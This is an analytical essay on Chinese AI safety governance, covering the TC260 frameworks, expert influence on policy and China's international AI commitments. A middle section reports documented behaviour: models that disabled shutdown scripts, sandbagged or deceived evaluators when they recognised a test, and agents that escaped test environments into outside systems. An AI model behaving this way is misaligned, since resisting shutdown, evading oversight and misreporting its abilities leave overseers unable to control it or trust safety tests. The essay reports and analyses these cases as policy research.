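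TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns in one sentence that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". The only countermeasure it pairs with this scenario is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and fields affecting public health and safety should have efficient emergency controls. This doesn't address the risk very well, because a model that began copying itself inside a software company might fall outside those sectors, and an emergency control is of little use against a system that has already bypassed it.

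The first version also placed the duty of human control on users. A hospital or ministry that bought an AI system was supposed to keep it "subject to human control", while the guidelines for developers said little about control beyond being able to return a product to an earlier version. For loss of control, the main duty should fall on developers, because a hospital can refuse an AI system's advice but can't redesign the model. One of TC260's broader proposals would have covered developers by requiring the registration of systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold, much as Zhang Linghan's group had proposed for "critical AI" six months earlier. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold either.

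Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version of the framework as more like a "declaration". The second version, of 15 September 2025, was more practical. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that TC260 kept the overall structure, mainly refining the risk categories and introducing grading. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, writes that leading companies took part in the drafting, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei listed in the acknowledgements. The companies' involvement makes the document more credible as a technical guide, because their engineers would have to build any circuit breaker, but it also gave them a chance to object to anything too expensive.

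Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also writing for the CAC, called the shift in aim from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap". These commentators were explaining a document that the CAC was promoting, so some enthusiasm was to be expected. The change in the text is still real, because a principle applies to the whole document, while an item at the end of a risk list is easy to ignore.

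Version 2.0 made less progress on weapons than it first appears. As Sheehan and Singer point out, it describes the danger in more detail, including the possibility that extremists could use a model's search functions to find knowledge about weapons. But its proposal to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data repeats Version 1.0 word for word. Filtering training data also does little to stop a model from finding the missing material on the internet, which is the risk the new passage describes.

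### What is new in Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with a sentence taken whole from Xi's speech in Shanghai, and its principle on loss of control ends with another. Xi may also have borrowed from TC260. He had warned of "inherent and derivative" risks, which are TC260's categories, and "prevent loss of control" was in the title of the 2025 principle ten months before he used the words.

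The most striking new claim is in the preface, where TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In 2021, Gao Wen's group had described this as a future danger. TC260 adds that people should watch carefully whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. The response it calls for, "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), is mild by comparison, since monitoring alone would satisfy it.

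The section on principles contains a related promise to "actively study" shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risk (灾难性风险). This is not an agreement to adopt any rules, and the document doesn't specify what they might forbid. The same sentence describes AI innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务). The reference to catastrophic risk is new, but innovation already had priority in 2024, so the wording is not a retreat from safety.

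The first version listed threats to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals as risks that call for timely measures. By the third version, the list also included threats to human survival and development. A regulator could cite this wording to justify early action against a dangerous model, if another law gave it the power to act.

#### Models that resist shutdown

Framework 3.0 moves the evidence for loss of control to the first part of its risk catalogue. TC260 divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from using it, and the derivative effects on society. The inherent risks now include the "unexpected behaviour" of models, listed next to hallucination. According to TC260, a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities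 and refuse users' commands.

A boxed note gives examples. Some models kept working after users told them to stop, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to do so. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolated environments and entered real outside systems. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes AI systems harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder to trust.

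This is a much better account of loss of control than the one in Version 1.0. It doesn't assume that a model is self-aware or seeks power. A model with an ordinary goal, such as a high score, can work around its operators because they interfere with that goal. Engineers can also test for this behavior, for example by telling a model to stop mid-task and seeing what it does, whereas there is no agreed test for self-awareness.

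TC260 attributes the examples to industry reports and doesn't name any company, so the Framework's general wording applies equally to American and Chinese systems. Without names, a Chinese reader could assume that the problem is American, since several of the best-known cases are. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. But The Straits Times also reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a British government testing environment in August, only weeks before the Framework appeared.

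Models that hide their abilities are a particular problem for the rest of the document, which relies heavily on testing. If a company tests whether its new model can break into a bank's network, and the model recognises the test and fails on purpose, the company will record a lower level of intelligence than the model really has. That level is one factor in TC260's risk grade, and the countermeasures depend on the grade, so the most deceptive model could receive the lightest supervision. Grading by scale of use also repeats a weakness of the Scholars' Draft, because an unreleased model would count as small.

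In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, a deputy director at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described combining companies' own assessments with outside verification and official spot checks. These three checks help against a dishonest company, but they help less against a model that behaves well whenever anybody is checking, unless the inspectors use methods the model can't recognise. Li also promised to keep adjusting the tests as the technology changes, which would help somewhat.

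#### Agents and cyberattack

Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told 央视新闻, state television's news service, that the biggest change since late 2025 had been the shift from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. What an agent does online can have physical consequences. TC260 therefore gave agents a risk category of their own, along with "embodied" AI (robots and other systems with a physical presence). The annexe on managing agent risks is nine pages long, three times the length of the one on grading.

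The listed risks of agents are mostly practical. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand what its user wants, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false information in its long-term memory and act on it later. An agent that books travel and has access to a company's bank account could cause a serious loss in any of these ways without being especially intelligent. Most of these risks would be familiar to a cybersecurity specialist, who would start by limiting the agent's access.

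The passage on cyberattack goes further, with TC260 describing an agent that has a legitimate task but goes beyond the rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack. In severe cases, this could cause a large security incident without warning. Version 1.0 treated AI only as a tool that made human attackers more efficient. The difference matters for prevention because police would have no criminal to look for before such an attack. The people responsible would be those who gave the agent its permissions or failed to isolate it.

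#### Open models, closed models and foreign export controls

Version 1.0 recommended open source as a way to secure the supply of AI software. The second version contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but its only countermeasure was to assess security flaws more thoroughly. In the third, TC260 explains the central difficulty, which is that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and the developer can't repair all the copies. Wen's television interviewer added that the new version draws red lines around how people download and use such models. These are hard to enforce once a model is on someone's own computer, and criminals are unlikely to follow non-binding guidance.

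In the same paragraph, TC260 criticises closed models, saying that their makers alone set the safety rules, outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. Its criticisms of open and closed models are both fair, but pairing them is convenient for China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models, while the strongest American ones are closed. The day before TC260 released the document, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a government outlet that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model.

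The passage on supply chains is also plainly political. It states that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. Version 1.0 contained a nearly identical complaint. A sudden loss of chips can reasonably be considered a risk to a hospital that depends on them, but it has little to do with whether a system is safe to use. Because anquan means both "safety" and "security", it is easy to list a trade dispute alongside a model that resists shutdown. China was also restricting exports by late October, when Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the country's new AI export controls and judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

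### What binds companies and what signals intent

A Chinese company can't be fined simply for departing from the Framework. Wen called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise a company, and suggested that following it would also win users' trust. The point about regulators is more persuasive, at least for companies that need the CAC's approval for a public service. It is less persuasive for a model used only inside the company.

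The May 2026 opinion on agents is closer to a set of instructions. According to AI Spectrum India's *China expands AI governance framework to address agent security challenges*, it was issued by the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. They list "operational loss of control" among the security risks, ask developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and want users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times writes that developers are "required" to do this, but an opinion of this kind normally directs officials, so it would affect companies mainly through later rules and inspections. Users can keep the final say over a single payment by approving it, but they can't sensibly approve each of the ten thousand small steps an agent might take in a night's programming.

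Framework ideas acquire more force when TC260 or another body turns them into standards. The table shows how far some of them have got.

| Idea | What followed | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content (1.0) | National labelling standard, in effect since September 2025 | Mandatory |
| Emergency plans and response (1.0) | TC260 practice guide for generative AI services, September 2025 | Voluntary |
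| Grading of risks (2.0) | Call for organisations to help draft a standard, ten days after release | None until TC260 finishes it |
| Limits on what agents may do | Industry guide to assistant agents, June 2026 | Voluntary |

TC260 can move quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that in January 2025, four months after the first Framework, it published a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the Framework. In May 2026, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations met in Shanghai to discuss 16 further proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

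The labelling standard has gone furthest, probably because it serves the CAC's oldest concern, what people see online. Companies can also apply it cheaply, and inspectors can check it by looking at a picture. A standard for shutting down a model that resists shutdown would first need a reliable test. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, acknowledged on state television that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed, although the measures in the document under discussion depend on such tests.

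The guide to assistant agents came from Xinhuanet (the state news agency's website) and CAICT. It has five levels, from L1 for basic protection to L5 for products that can resist sophisticated, long-running attacks. A higher level means a more secure product, whereas a higher grade in TC260's system means more risk. Some requirements would help to keep control of an agent. Developers should isolate its operations in a sandbox, have a person review dangerous actions and monitor how groups of agents behave together. For financial services, a person must review every operation that moves money. The drafting group also recommends connecting agents to an authoritative source of knowledge, and mentions that Xinhua offers one.

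Courts might give the Framework some indirect force. The Supreme People's Court told judges to consider what a company could technically have done to prevent harm. Its official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the greater the duty of care its developers and providers have relative to users (Yablonskaya 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). If an agent ignored a command to stop and damaged someone's files, the owner's lawyer could show the judge that TC260 had described the same behaviour in September 2026. The developer would then struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

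## Have beliefs changed, or only the vocabulary?

Official language about loss of control has clearly changed since 2017, but it is harder to tell whether the people who write and approve it think differently. Scholars have reasons to repeat a leader's phrase whether or not they agree, and a regulator can add a risk to a list without planning to do much about it. People can also hold a belief for years before they publish it. In the interview *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Sheehan recalled that in about 2022 people in China sometimes discussed AI safety in private, although it had no place in mainstream policy debate. Some of what looks like new concern may therefore be old concern that people now feel free to voice.

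### Counting papers

One way to look for a change is to count publications. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI collected papers and preprints on frontier AI safety with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. The average rose from 6 a month in the seven months from April 2023 to nearly 15 a month in the following six.

The increase began in late 2023, just after the leadership endorsed human control of AI and well before the Third Plenum called for AI safety supervision. Technical papers usually take months to write, so many of the researchers had probably started before either event. ChatGPT is a more likely cause, because it gave them a new problem and a new kind of system to experiment on.

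Concordia AI counted only research on large models and on AI models for science. This kept the dataset consistent but excluded many safety papers that use smaller models, which is partly why research on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model) looked scarce. The count also excluded work on autonomous weapons and on protecting models from theft. Concordia AI listed a research group as a main one if, on at least three papers, a member was among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work. Eleven groups qualified. An earlier list had 13 but used a lower threshold, so the drop doesn't mean that interest fell.

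A bigger problem with the count is that research on large models of every kind took off after ChatGPT. If the total number of papers had doubled over the same months, the 150 percent rise in safety papers would have increased their share of the total by only a quarter. "Safety" is also a broad category. The research that Concordia AI describes includes a Tianjin University benchmark that tests models for power-seeking, which is closely related to loss of control, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark that has little to do with it and tests, among other things, for Chinese values such as harmony.

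Researchers who want to measure trends in law journals usually search CNKI, China's main database of academic articles. They then run the results through CiteSpace, a program that groups keywords that often appear together and shows when each became popular. This could show roughly when "legal subject" gave way to "generative AI". It would be much less useful for detecting a change of belief, because articles on data leaks and on runaway models can both carry the keyword 人工智能安全, "AI safety/security". Keywords also don't show which side an author took, so Liu Yanhong's attack on articles about robot personhood would count as one more article on that topic.

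Universities' hiring and promotion rules also make it hard to tell whether beliefs have changed. These rules helped produce the surge of articles on personhood after the State Council raised the question of AI as a legal subject in 2017, and they now reward scholars for writing about governance and controllability. One would therefore expect those keywords to become more common after the 2024 plenum even if no jurist had changed their mind.

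Counts also miss whatever people can't publish. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 podcast, Sheehan tentatively suggested that Chinese experts have been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists using AI to make weapons because China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, disagreed because he considers the Party exceptionally prone to planning for the worst case. The host, Jordan Schneider, said that people in China can hardly discuss terrorism or organised crime in public. If he is right, the small number of Chinese articles on terrorist use of AI is poor evidence of how much people there worry about it.

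Two English-language newsletters probably also show their readers more Chinese concern about frontier risk than the Chinese press does, though neither is misleading anyone. ChinAI, which translates Chinese writing on AI, lets readers vote on what to cover, and they chose a safety topic for *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The other newsletter, among the fullest English sources on the subject, comes from Concordia AI, which works to promote AI safety. The China AI Bulletin complains that people who discuss international coordination often have an "incomplete or outdated picture" of what people in China are doing. It offers briefings to fix this, so it has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right.

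### What officials mean by safety

In August 2024 Sheehan argued that concern about extreme risk had spread from leading scientists into policy circles. His best evidence was that the Third Plenum's decision treats AI safety as a matter of public safety. He told Colville that the Party had earlier used the word "safety" mostly to mean ideological and political security.

The documents that followed the plenum were less clear. An official explainer referred to AI's effects on jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly mention frontier risk. A *People's Daily* article came close, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. When Colville asked what the Party's top leaders understood about AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know".

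Writing for the China Media Project a year later, Colville himself argued against Sheehan. He relied mainly on standards that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. They require developers to guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values", and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update every month. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions, which tests whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards.

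The China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The chatbots from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's chatbot named some but added official language about national unity.

The chatbot test is good evidence that the CAC enforces political control over what chatbots produce. Sheehan doesn't deny this, and in 2025 Sheehan and Singer described the Party's focus on information content as "unwavering". But a government can censor a chatbot's answers about Uyghurs and still worry that a more capable model might resist shutdown, so the test can't show that officials don't have that worry.

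Comparing two versions of the same paragraph is more informative. In the opening statement of principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, TC260 promised to safeguard "national sovereignty" and security. The corresponding paragraph of the third version, from 2026, drops this promise and adds the promise to study shared rules for catastrophic risk. If safety meant only political security to the drafters, they would have had little reason to make that change. But they didn't abandon political security. The first principle still lists national security among the interests it protects. The list of model risks also includes attackers who trick a model into producing "illegal information", a term that covers banned political content. That item comes directly before the one on models that deceive their evaluators.

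Sheehan and Singer found that the second version had already treated AI's effect on labour much more seriously than the first, which mentioned it only vaguely. The new language on loss of control may simply reflect the drafters taking more of AI's possible effects seriously, although foreign safety researchers tend to conclude from it that China is coming round to their view.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, combines these concerns in a different order. Lee reports that Chen's essay of September 2026 listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest, and called for stronger Party leadership, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology. In an essay the year before, he had asked for technology to be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", which AI Safety in China took as a sign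 of concern about loss of control. The phrase seems to be weak evidence of that, since the State Council had used the same three adjectives in 2017 to describe how the AI industry should develop.

Sorting the documents by how much force they have resolves much of the disagreement. The CAC's approval process, which can keep a product off the market, mostly tests content. Standards and statutes have so far done little to address frontier risk. According to AI Safety in China, the first national AI security standards covered only current harms. The newsletter also found that a guide to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, and that the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that regulators still focused mainly on content, and that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter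 of compliance.

So the China Media Project is largely right about what companies have to do, and Sheehan about what officials have begun to consider. Sheehan's account has become more cautious. In the ChinaTalk discussion, he said he had asked people involved in the 2025 Framework what its new safety language reflected. They told him, in his paraphrase, that the subject was on the agenda but that "we don't know what we think about it".

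### How "under human control" reached the leadership

The case for expert influence relies heavily on the sentence about human control. The science ministry's advisers wrote it in 2021, and Xi adopted it in his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. *The State of AI Safety in China* records that the premier and the foreign minister spoke about human control in early 2024.

This is good evidence that academics supplied language that leaders later used, but weaker evidence that they changed the leaders' minds. An official drafting a foreign-policy statement in 2023 needed wording that other governments would welcome and nobody in Beijing would object to, and a sentence from a ministry committee would have met both needs. The Initiative also left out the right to halt a system, the part of the 2021 text that would have constrained developers.

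The public record also does not show a simple path from scientists to officials. At Davos in January 2024, the premier discussed "red lines" that AI must not cross if humanity is to avoid existential risks. Scientists at the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues issued their well-known statement on red lines two months later. Chinese experts may already have been using the idea in private, or the premier's staff may have found it in foreign writing.

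Zheng Nanning's briefing to the Politburo on AI in April 2025 is a better sign that leaders have heard the scientists' argument. He warned about loss of control at the Shanghai conference that July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He may well have told the Politburo the same thing, and Xi called for early warning and emergency response at the April session. But the leadership chose him to speak, so the invitation may reflect an interest it already had. Gao Wen's briefing is even weaker evidence, because he gave it in 2018, three years before his paper on catastrophic risk.

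The scholars' draft laws are a counterexample. Academics have published four since 2023, but the legislature has not passed any AI law. In September 2025 Geopolitechs wrote that academics and commentators were debating AI governance intensely, but their discussions seemed "to have limited influence on actual policymaking". The CAC preferred to stay influential through TC260's yearly frameworks and was in no hurry to write new binding rules.

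That criticism fits legal scholars better than computer scientists, since technical experts help write the frameworks. In 2026 Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory became chair of a new working group on AI safety standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting on 31 March. His four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency centre, the think tank CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and an information-security testing centre. Zhou can put frontier risk on the group's agenda, but he will need the agreement of colleagues whose employers deal with more immediate problems.

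Experts seem to have had the most success where their advice was easy to follow. The leadership adopted a sentence about human control, and in 2023 the CAC accepted scholars' proposals to loosen its rules on generative AI. The government has not yet accepted a licence for dangerous models or a power to stop their development, either of which would be a much harder test of experts' influence.

### Three explanations and their timing

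Experts may have persuaded officials, officials may have reacted to what AI systems could do, or writers may have followed the Party's line. Each explanation predicts a different order of events.

| Explanation | Predicted timing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by experts | Experts warn first, and officials later adopt their wording and their proposals | Officials adopted the wording after two years, but few of the costly proposals |
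| Reaction to capabilities and incidents | Texts change soon after an event and describe it | Largely true in 2023 and 2026, but the expert committee wrote its norms before ChatGPT |
| Adaptation to the Party line | A term spreads after a leader uses it, in the same words | True of much writing in 2025 and 2026, but not of the scientists' early warnings |

The reaction to events is easiest to see in 2026, when TC260 added escapes from test environments to its Framework soon after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3. According to AI Safety in China, a major standards body had already published a 90-page report that year listing 11 threats from agents and proposing eight standards, after more scattered warnings about agents such as OpenClaw. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) also links the more intense debate to the escapes from testing.

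Companies also changed what they did. According to the headlines of AI Safety in China for September and October 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance had a new safety department and Kimi had curbs on cyber offence. These steps are better evidence of real concern than a speech, because a company gives up something when it delays or restricts a product. They also suggest that Asia Society's summer 2026 description of the laboratories may already be going out of date.

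Events can't be the whole explanation, however, because people have to interpret them. When ChatGPT appeared, the CAC first responded with a rule mainly about content and data. When Anthropic's Mythos showed what AI could do in cyberattacks, some contacts told Sheehan that Chinese officials considered it an ordinary cybersecurity problem, while others said the officials seemed "pretty shook". The same news can lead to better firewalls or to worries about losing control of machines, and scientists such as Yao and Gao had already put forward the second interpretation. Sheehan attributes the change mostly to the technology and partly to groups inside China that promoted the issue. That seems about right, with new capabilities explaining when the texts changed and the experts helping to explain why they included loss of control.

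Adaptation to the Party line explains much of the later repetition. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for "strengthening risk-awareness and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable", as People's Daily (2026) translated it. The newspaper repeated the formula on 26 August, and TC260 put it in the preface of its Framework three weeks later. In academic writing, Zhu's *AI Empowerment of National Security* opens with a line from the Third Plenum and another from Xi's Politburo session. Such openings are normal in Chinese scholarship, so the phrase "under human control" in a text written after July 2026 is very weak evidence of what its author believes.

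But this explanation doesn't account for the origin of the idea. Huang Tiejun wrote about a machine superbrain in 2015 and Gao's group published its warning in 2021, when no Party leader was asking for such writing. The official line also doesn't seem very strict. CAICT ranked loss of control medium-to-low two months after TC260 had made preventing it a principle. CAICT would probably not have published that ranking if the leadership had required everyone to treat the danger as urgent. Texts like this, which depart from the official emphasis, are better evidence of belief than texts that repeat it.

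Singer and Sheehan explain the timing differently, arguing that policy alternates between control and growth as China's view of its own technology and economy changes. This fits the binding rules quite well, since the CAC softened its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, when China had fallen behind and needed growth. But it fits the vocabulary poorly, because the leadership endorsed human control only three months later. Talking about human control does little to slow a country that is trying to catch up, while regulating for it may slow the country a lot.

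In the ChinaTalk discussion, Sheehan described a similar sequence in China's regulation of the internet. The state first controls a technology's effect on public opinion, then uses the technology for economic growth, and only afterwards deals with its wider social effects. He placed AI at the start of the last stage, citing the April 2026 rules on human-like chatbots. If the pattern holds, the lack of binding rules on frontier risk so far may reflect the stage China had reached more than what its officials believe. Such rules should then begin to appear fairly soon, and if they don't, that would count against the theory.

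### Lawyers and scientists

Part of the apparent change comes from comparing different people. The debate of 2017 and 2018 took place largely in law journals, where Guo and Feng mentioned superintelligence and then set it aside. The best-known warnings of the 2020s came from computer scientists, several of whom had never taken part in the argument over robot personhood. A 2018 *Oriental Law* article and a 2024 speech by Andrew Yao differ greatly in emphasis, but they could do so even if neither author had changed their mind.

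The two groups still work largely apart. In 2026, one issue of AI Safety in China covered both the Nanjing jurists' draft law and the standards body's report on agents. The draft law dealt mainly with banned uses and companies' duties, and the report with technical threats. Exceptions include the value alignment clause in the 2024 Scholars' Draft and Zhou Hui's proposed "safety valve". But most jurists who write about AI have moved from personhood to liability, copyright and legislation, and relatively few have written about catastrophic risk.

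Following the same people over time is a fairer test, and few of them appear to have changed their beliefs. Yuan Zeng restated the case for limited personality in 2020, and Liu Xianquan defended his research on robot crime against its critics that year. Yao was raising safety issues in public talks from about 2020, and did so more often and more urgently after ChatGPT. Gao was calling AGI a distant possibility three years after his paper, so he does not seem to have become more alarmed. Zhang Linghan changed position on open-source models and on how soon China needs a general law, but those are questions of legislative design.

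The clearest change is in the kind of expert officials needed. In 2017 the State Council wanted the AI legal subject clarified, which was a job for lawyers. After ChatGPT, officials needed people who could explain what large models might do, and scientists who had worried about this for years were well placed to help. Their position is less secure than their prominence suggests. Lee judges that the frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the security agencies and the ministries that promote industry. Those bodies can consult Yao or Zhou Bowen when an incident makes the subject urgent and stop once the urgency passes.

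## Which international safety commitments has China accepted or declined?

Breaking a promise to another government is more awkward than quietly ceasing to consult a scientist, so what China has signed or refused to sign is better evidence than its leaders' vocabulary. The table covers intergovernmental texts and talks, none of which is legally binding.

| Date | Text or talks | Main promise | China | Can outsiders check it? | What followed |
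|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Responsible military use | Endorsed | No | Further summits in 2024 and 2026 |
| Nov 2023 | American declaration on military AI | Testing, trained operators, a way to switch systems off | Stayed out | Hardly | More than 50 states endorsed it |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint study of frontier risk | Signed | Only whether states take part | An international scientific report |
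| May 2024 | Geneva talks with the US | An exchange of views | Attended | Only that they met | No second round |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Attended, didn't sign | Yes, if governments publish the thresholds | No common thresholds at the next summit |
| Sept 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | More detailed principles for armed forces | Stayed out | Hardly | A third summit in 2026 |
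| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi statement, Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | No | No formal talks on AI risk until 2026 |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI | Signed | No | No safety protocols |
| Feb 2026 | Military AI declaration, A Coruña | Principles for military use | Stayed out, as did the US | Hardly | Only 35 of 85 countries signed |
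| Sept 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel with the US | Talks, and a line for AI incidents | Agreed | Whether meetings happen | Next round due in November |
| Nov 2026 | Reported understanding with the US, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions | No written confirmation | No | Leaders due to meet again in December |

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, although some British politicians objected. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union declared there that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The Chinese government therefore acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm from AI nearly three years before TC260 promised, in its third Framework, to study rules for it.

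The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to very little in practice. They agreed to identify risks together and build a shared scientific understanding of them, but each government could choose its own policies. The most tangible result was the International AI Safety Report, whose advisory panel included Zeng Yi as China's nominee. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed that states should help test the most capable models before and after release.

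At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Their examples were models that could help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. China attended but didn't sign. It may have disliked the thresholds, or it may equally have disliked joining a process whose main sponsors had issued their own declaration the day before, at a leaders' session in which China took no part.

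China signed the Paris AI summit's statement in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to Paris as Xi's special representative, whereas it had sent a vice minister to Bletchley. But the 60-odd signatories mainly endorsed AI development, with safety and trust as conditions for it, and the summit produced no concrete safety protocols. Because Paris had less safety content than Bletchley, China's signature there is weaker evidence of concern about frontier risk, even though its representative was more senior.

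A few weeks before Paris, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that China "will not engage in reckless international competition". How much this assures other countries depends on who decides what is reckless. Ding also called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI points out that when officials previously used this term about finance, concrete action tended to follow.

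### Military AI and the nuclear statement

About 60 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the Call to Action at The Hague in February 2023. China then did not endorse the more specific declaration drafted by the United States. Its measures include ensuring that armed forces can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

That rule should not have been hard for Chinese officials to accept in principle, since it resembles the right to halt a system in the science ministry's 2021 norms. China therefore more likely stayed out because of American sponsorship and military secrecy than because of the rule itself. It has been similarly careful about autonomous weapons. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

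In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific promise about AI that China has made to another power. It followed talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which Biden and Xi had arranged in California the previous November. The American side said it had raised concerns there about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said it had objected to American technology restrictions. Although the talks ended without a joint statement, Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits them with producing the Lima agreement.

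Both governments put the sentence into their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. They probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since there is no sign that either wanted a machine to launch its missiles. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar promise in 2022. The promise covers only who makes the decision. A president with five minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles still makes the decision, but can hardly check whether the warning is true. No foreign inspector could confirm that the promise is being kept, because that would mean examining a state's most secret systems.

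### What China has proposed itself

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 was a statement of principles. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in Shanghai in July 2025, has 13 proposals, and some are more demanding than anything China has signed abroad. According to Concordia AI, they include:

- risk assessments, emergency response and a global framework for sharing information about threats
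- shared platforms for safety tests that countries would recognise from one another
- ways of tracing misuse
- a compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source AI

Mutual recognition of test results would be a considerable step. If a laboratory in Shanghai tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, Singapore's officials would have to know how the laboratory ran the test, and trust it, before accepting the result. But everything in the plan is voluntary. The conference issued it, rather than the central government directly, and it names no ministry to carry it out.

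The plan supported the early launch of two United Nations bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That part did move forward, and the dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). China prefers the United Nations partly because developing countries are the majority there and no group of American allies can set the agenda alone.

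At the same 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. State media listed three aims: cooperation on innovation, closing the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinated governance. Two of the three are about access to AI. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international bodies, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design the organization. The discussion there seems to have focused on developing countries. The organization could one day run the shared tests in the Action Plan, but the announced aims would not require it or China to do so.

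### What Chinese companies promised

Chinese companies have promised more than the government has. At Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese firm Zhipu was among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and two other Chinese startups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. By the end of 2025, METR, an American group that evaluates models, had counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published policies of this kind. The eight without one included all three Chinese firms.

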